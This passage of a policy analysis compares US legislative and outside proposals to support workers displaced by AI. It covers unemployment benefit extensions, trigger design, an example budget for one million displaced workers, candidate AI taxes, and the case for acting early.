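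The bill would also lengthen benefits when unemployment is high, and they could last 52 weeks once the rate reached 8.5 percent, according to Blake (2026) in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. A new program, Transition Wages, would offer people displaced by technology up to 26 additional weeks of support while they retrain, with income support possible for as long as two years. The program pays people while they study, so it is not wage insurance, despite its name. Officials would also have to decide whether each applicant lost her job because of technology, the kind of question that caused so much trouble under TAA.

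Under Wyden's bill, people without unemployment insurance, such as gig workers, could claim a jobseeker's allowance. The bill builds on Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, which set the allowance at $250 a week, normally for 26 weeks, and also covered people looking for their first job. On those terms, a graduate looking for a first job could get $6,500.

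Wyden has drafted a separate bill to help pay for aid to workers by taxing data center operators and ending several of their tax breaks, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Congress could pass either bill without the other. The benefits bill has three co-sponsors, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. But Wyden released it in October only as a draft, and Blake expects it to struggle in a Republican-controlled committee. The Trump administration, by contrast, has proposed requiring claimants to do more job searches each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits*.

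Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), taxes on digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies would finance the AI Horizon Fund. Congress would provide an initial $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. The fund would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of former pay for 26 weeks, support small businesses, and pay for service jobs that lead to careers requiring human judgment or physical presence. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it, and his office did not respond when Roll Call asked how much the taxes would raise.

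Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists the bill's supporters, including Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary who now heads RAISE US, and Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser. Sperling argues that service jobs could give experience to young people who are losing entry-level work to AI. Some supporters could benefit from the spending, including the president of Arizona State University and a Teamsters local that expects the bill's fund to support apprenticeships.

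Representative Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August. According to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a new Work Protection Administration would give states, cities, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions grants to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The House has referred the bill to two committees.

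Large AI companies would pay for these jobs through a tax on either their AI revenue or the tokens (small units of data) that their models process, whichever tax was higher. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2 percent of the tokens' value and 3 percent of AI revenue. A company that processed $200 million worth of tokens and had $100 million in AI revenue would pay the $4 million token tax, since the revenue tax would be $3 million.

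Senator Bernie Sanders would go further by requiring AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to give half their stock to a public fund. The fund would pay dividends to taxpayers, whether or not they had lost a job. Bipartisan bills are much more modest. Osmonbekov describes one that would improve the tracking of AI layoffs and study rapid retraining, and another that would give employers a tax credit of up to $2,500 a year for each worker they train in AI skills. Neither bill would replace a displaced worker's lost pay.

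### Plans from outside Congress

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude AI models, published a framework in June that matches its proposals to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for keeping and redeploying staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, aid for hard-hit industries, payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job |
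| Above past peaks | Larger and longer income support; possibly a universal basic income or public stakes in AI companies |

Anthropic profits when companies adopt AI, so it has an interest in measures that make the resulting job losses easier to accept. Some of its proposals would help it or its customers. The tax credits would go to companies that adopt AI and move staff to different roles, and the job-matching platforms it wants governments to invest in would run on AI. But Anthropic also says it would support rules to slow displacement if unemployment reached around 10 percent, provided they applied to every company, and that it is willing to pay its fair share of tax. It proposes no benefit amounts or tax rates, and says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for the highest tier.

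The investment accounts would do little for anyone displaced soon, as Anthropic acknowledges. If an account earned 5 percent a year, $1,000 deposited today would be worth $1,158 in three years and $1,629 in ten.

Research groups have mostly proposed stronger general insurance against job loss. The Economic Policy Institute, an openly pro-labor group that calls itself "the working peoples' think tank," published *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, which would strengthen support for people who lose a job for any reason. Equitable Growth argues that unemployment insurance would not be enough if AI displaced very large numbers of workers. Litan's proposal and the New York bill include wage insurance, which Wyden's bill lacks.

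### How the proposals compare with past programs

| Proposal | Closest past program | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Longer benefits in a slump (Wyden, Anthropic) | Extensions after 2008 | Supported household spending; about one more week out of work; no clear gain in pay |
| Income and tuition during retraining (Wyden) | TAA | Conflicting studies; the stronger one found $50,000 more in earnings over ten years, but the yearly gain had gone by the end |
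| Allowance for people without insurance (Wyden, Anthropic) | Emergency pandemic benefits | Helped people pay for housing and food, though some waited months |
| Wage insurance (Anthropic) | TAA's version and the Canadian trial | Faster return to work in the US; little lasting effect in Canada |
| Service jobs leading to careers (Kelly) | Training designed with employers | Earnings up 14 to 39 percent, mostly for carefully screened low-wage workers |
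| Public grants to create jobs (Casar) | Redevelopment of military bases | Replaced 72 percent of civilian jobs by 2003; no count of displaced workers hired |
| Credits for keeping staff (Anthropic) | Training at defense firms before layoffs | 18 of 20 Massachusetts firms avoided layoffs; no comparison group |

Longer benefits and the jobseeker's allowance are the easiest to justify, because they only need to get money to people without work. Raising weekly benefits to 75 percent of previous pay is riskier. The worker in the first section's example would get $721 a week in benefits, and her new $40,000 job would pay $769. While her benefits lasted, she would gain only $48 a week before tax by taking the job, compared with $317 at today's 47 percent. Anthropic cites research showing that extended benefits in the last two major slumps did little to discourage job search, but extending benefits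 is different from raising them until they nearly match the wage of the next job. Wage insurance would reduce the problem. By covering half of her $10,000 pay cut, it would add $96 a week and triple her gain from working to $144.

The jobs Casar proposes could go to both graduates and older workers, who would not have to prove that AI had displaced them. But grant recipients would choose whom to hire, so displaced workers might not get the jobs. After base closures and factory losses, many of the new jobs went to other people. A laid-off accountant may also be a poor match for construction work, and would probably have to take a large pay cut to work in child care. Kelly's service jobs seem better suited to graduates, who need experience and have no old salary to replace.

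### When the money would start

Both the length of benefits in Wyden's bill and the tax rate in Casar's depend on triggers. Wyden's 2025 bill, which Bennet's summary describes in detail, would have started extra benefits when any one of three conditions was met:

- State or national unemployment averaged at least 5.5 percent over three months.
- The national three-month average was at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.
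- At least 5 percent of the labor force was receiving unemployment benefits.

The extra weeks would then increase in steps. Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4.5 percent and starts to rise by 0.2 points a month. If every step uses a three-month average, the triggers take effect as follows.

| Threshold | Extra weeks | Month reached |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point above the year's low | 13 | 4 |
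| 5.5% | 13 | 6 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 11 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 16 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 21 |

The half-point rule saves two months. Each step would also have to wait for the government to publish the figures, usually early in the following month. A worker laid off at the start of month 1 would use up her 26 regular and 13 extra weeks of benefits at the end of month 9. The next step would not begin until month 12, so she would have no benefits for about two months.

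The 2025 bill added the extra weeks to the regular 26, for a maximum of 78. Blake and CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) both describe the new bill as raising benefits from 26 weeks to 52. If 52 weeks is the total, the new bill offers fewer weeks of benefits than the 2025 bill.

The 2025 bill would also have fixed a serious flaw in one of the current triggers. That trigger requires the share of the labor force receiving benefits to be at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the two previous years. A state in a long slump can therefore lose extra benefits when unemployment is still high but no longer rising.

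Anthropic's thresholds are much further apart. It would make longer benefits automatic, but places them in the tier for unemployment of about 10 percent. After the recession that began in December 2007, the national rate did not reach 10 percent until October 2009, so a government that took the figure literally would have waited almost two years to extend benefits.

Casar would use a slightly broader statistic. According to PolicyRisk, the starting tax rates would apply while the "U-4" unemployment rate was 5 percent or less, and would increase if U-4 went above 5 percent. U-4 also counts people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. The tax would start one year after the bill became law, whatever the unemployment rate, so it could raise some money before a slump.

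All these triggers could miss heavy losses in a few occupations. Suppose AI displaces one million people a year and each is out of work for nine months. About 750,000 of them would be unemployed at any time. In a labor force of 170 million, that would add 0.44 points to the unemployment rate, just short of the half point needed to meet the rule. But if all one million came from the 6.1 million workers in the vulnerable occupations described in the previous section, about 12 percent of that group would be out of work.

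Graduates are even easier to miss. If 300,000 of them were looking for a first job, they would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Those who returned to college or took work in a café would not count as unemployed, even under U-4, and a trigger that counted people receiving regular unemployment benefits would miss all of these graduates. A displaced worker also stops counting as unemployed when she takes a lower-paid job, although about two-thirds of her loss is still to come. Anthropic suggests watching wages, underemployment and labor force participation as well, but sets no thresholds for them.

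A second trigger could use benefit claims from each occupation. If claims from former bookkeepers doubled within a year, for example, bookkeepers everywhere could get 13 extra weeks of benefits. The government would not need to determine whether AI caused the job losses. Small occupations would need a higher threshold, because one large layoff could double their claims. This trigger would still miss graduates, so they would need an allowance available at any unemployment rate, as in the 2025 bill.

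### A budget for one million displaced workers

The following example combines the benefits in Wyden's bill with wage insurance on TAA's terms. It assumes that one million people lose jobs paying $50,000, all claim benefits, and all are out of work for at least 39 weeks. A fifth then retrain for 26 weeks while drawing the same weekly benefit, at TAA's average training cost of $13,000. A third take jobs at $40,000 and receive wage insurance for 21 months. The rest either find jobs that pay as well as their old ones or do not return to work.

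| Help | People | Cost per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks of benefits at 75% of pay | 1,000,000 | $18,750 | $18.8 billion |
| 13 extra weeks | 1,000,000 | $9,375 | $9.4 billion |
| 26 weeks of income during retraining | 200,000 | $18,750 | $3.8 billion |
| Training | 200,000 | $13,000 | $2.6 billion |
| Wage insurance | 333,000 | $8,750 | $2.9 billion |
| Total | | | $37.4 billion |

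Ordinary benefits at 47 percent of pay would already cost $11.8 billion, so the additional cost is about $25.6 billion. If unemployment stayed just below the trigger, as in the example above, the government would not pay workers the $9.4 billion for extra weeks. If only three in five displaced workers claimed unemployment benefits, as in the 1980s, the total would fall to about $26 billion.

Under the package, a worker who found a $40,000 job after nine months would receive $36,875, or 32 percent of her discounted loss of $114,700. Ordinary benefits today would cover 10 percent. Without the extra weeks, the package would cover 24 percent.

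Helping people with the worst prospects would cost more. An allowance for 300,000 graduates would add about $2 billion. If 100,000 of the displaced workers were 60, bridge payments worth $130,000 per worker would cost $13 billion, or $10.2 billion after subtracting the unemployment benefits they would replace.

### Where the money would come from

Congress could choose from many possible taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI products and employers that automate, among others. Ramzanali warns that job losses would also shrink the existing tax base. As Anthropic points out, the United States taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital, so the government could collect a smaller share of the economy just as the cost of aid rises.

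A tax on excess profits, as in Kelly's bill, would take money from the companies that gain most but raise nothing from those growing quickly at a loss. A tax on tokens or revenue would raise money sooner, although it would tax a hospital that uses AI to read scans as much as a bank that uses it to replace clerks. A tax on data centers would fall on facilities that are easy to find, but many of them also do work unrelated to AI. A tax on employers that replace staff with AI would target displacement most directly, but the government would have to prove that AI caused the layoffs.

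If a million people lost their jobs each year, as in the example, the extra cost would be $25.6 billion a year. At its starting rate of 3 percent, Casar's tax would have to apply to about $855 billion of revenue to raise that much, but Casar would spend the money on public jobs instead. Kelly's initial $30 billion could cover the extra cost for about 14 months.

Wyden's bill would leave employers such as restaurants and builders paying part of the cost even if AI companies had caused the layoffs. States pay for regular unemployment benefits mainly through payroll taxes on employers in every industry. Under the bill, the federal government would pay the whole cost of extended benefits instead of half, but raising the regular benefit would still cost states about $7 billion in the example.

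Setting up a dedicated fund does not guarantee that it receives money, and the one for TAA never took effect. Kelly's initial appropriation would reduce this risk for the first year or two by letting payments start before revenue from the new taxes arrived.

### Should Congress wait?

People who favor waiting can point out that AI has not yet caused mass layoffs in the United States, and that economists disagree about how much of the decline in youth hiring is due to AI. A program that Congress designs now might help the wrong people or solve the wrong problem. Anthropic itself warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make matters worse if demand for human work fell permanently. Higher benefits and taxes would also impose costs immediately, and a tax on AI could slow improvements that make most people better off.

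Supporters of early action reply that aid designed after the damage becomes obvious arrives too late. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* calls uncertainty "no excuse" for failing to help workers now, and Monroe's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* (2026) also recommends investing in support before any disruption. The defense drawdown illustrates this danger. When Clinton announced his five-year plan in 1993, about half of the private defense jobs that would be lost were already gone, although the government had known for years that military spending was falling.

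Spending more money sooner might not have been enough in the 1990s, because much of the conversion budget went to technology projects that would have done little for laid-off workers even if they had started in 1989. Early action is easiest to justify for measures that cost little unless people lose their jobs. A better trigger costs almost nothing while unemployment is low, and faster payment systems would be useful in any recession. Congress has less reason to hurry with large training or construction programs, because it does not yet know which occupations will shrink or where the displaced workers will live.

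Even a law passed early in 2027 would take time to help workers. Casar's tax would not begin until 2028, and states could wait until January 2028 to pay the higher benefits in Wyden's bill. Many states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which could delay payments further. If Congress waited for a clear rise in layoffs before writing a law, many of the first people affected would use up their 26 weeks of benefits before the new help arrived.
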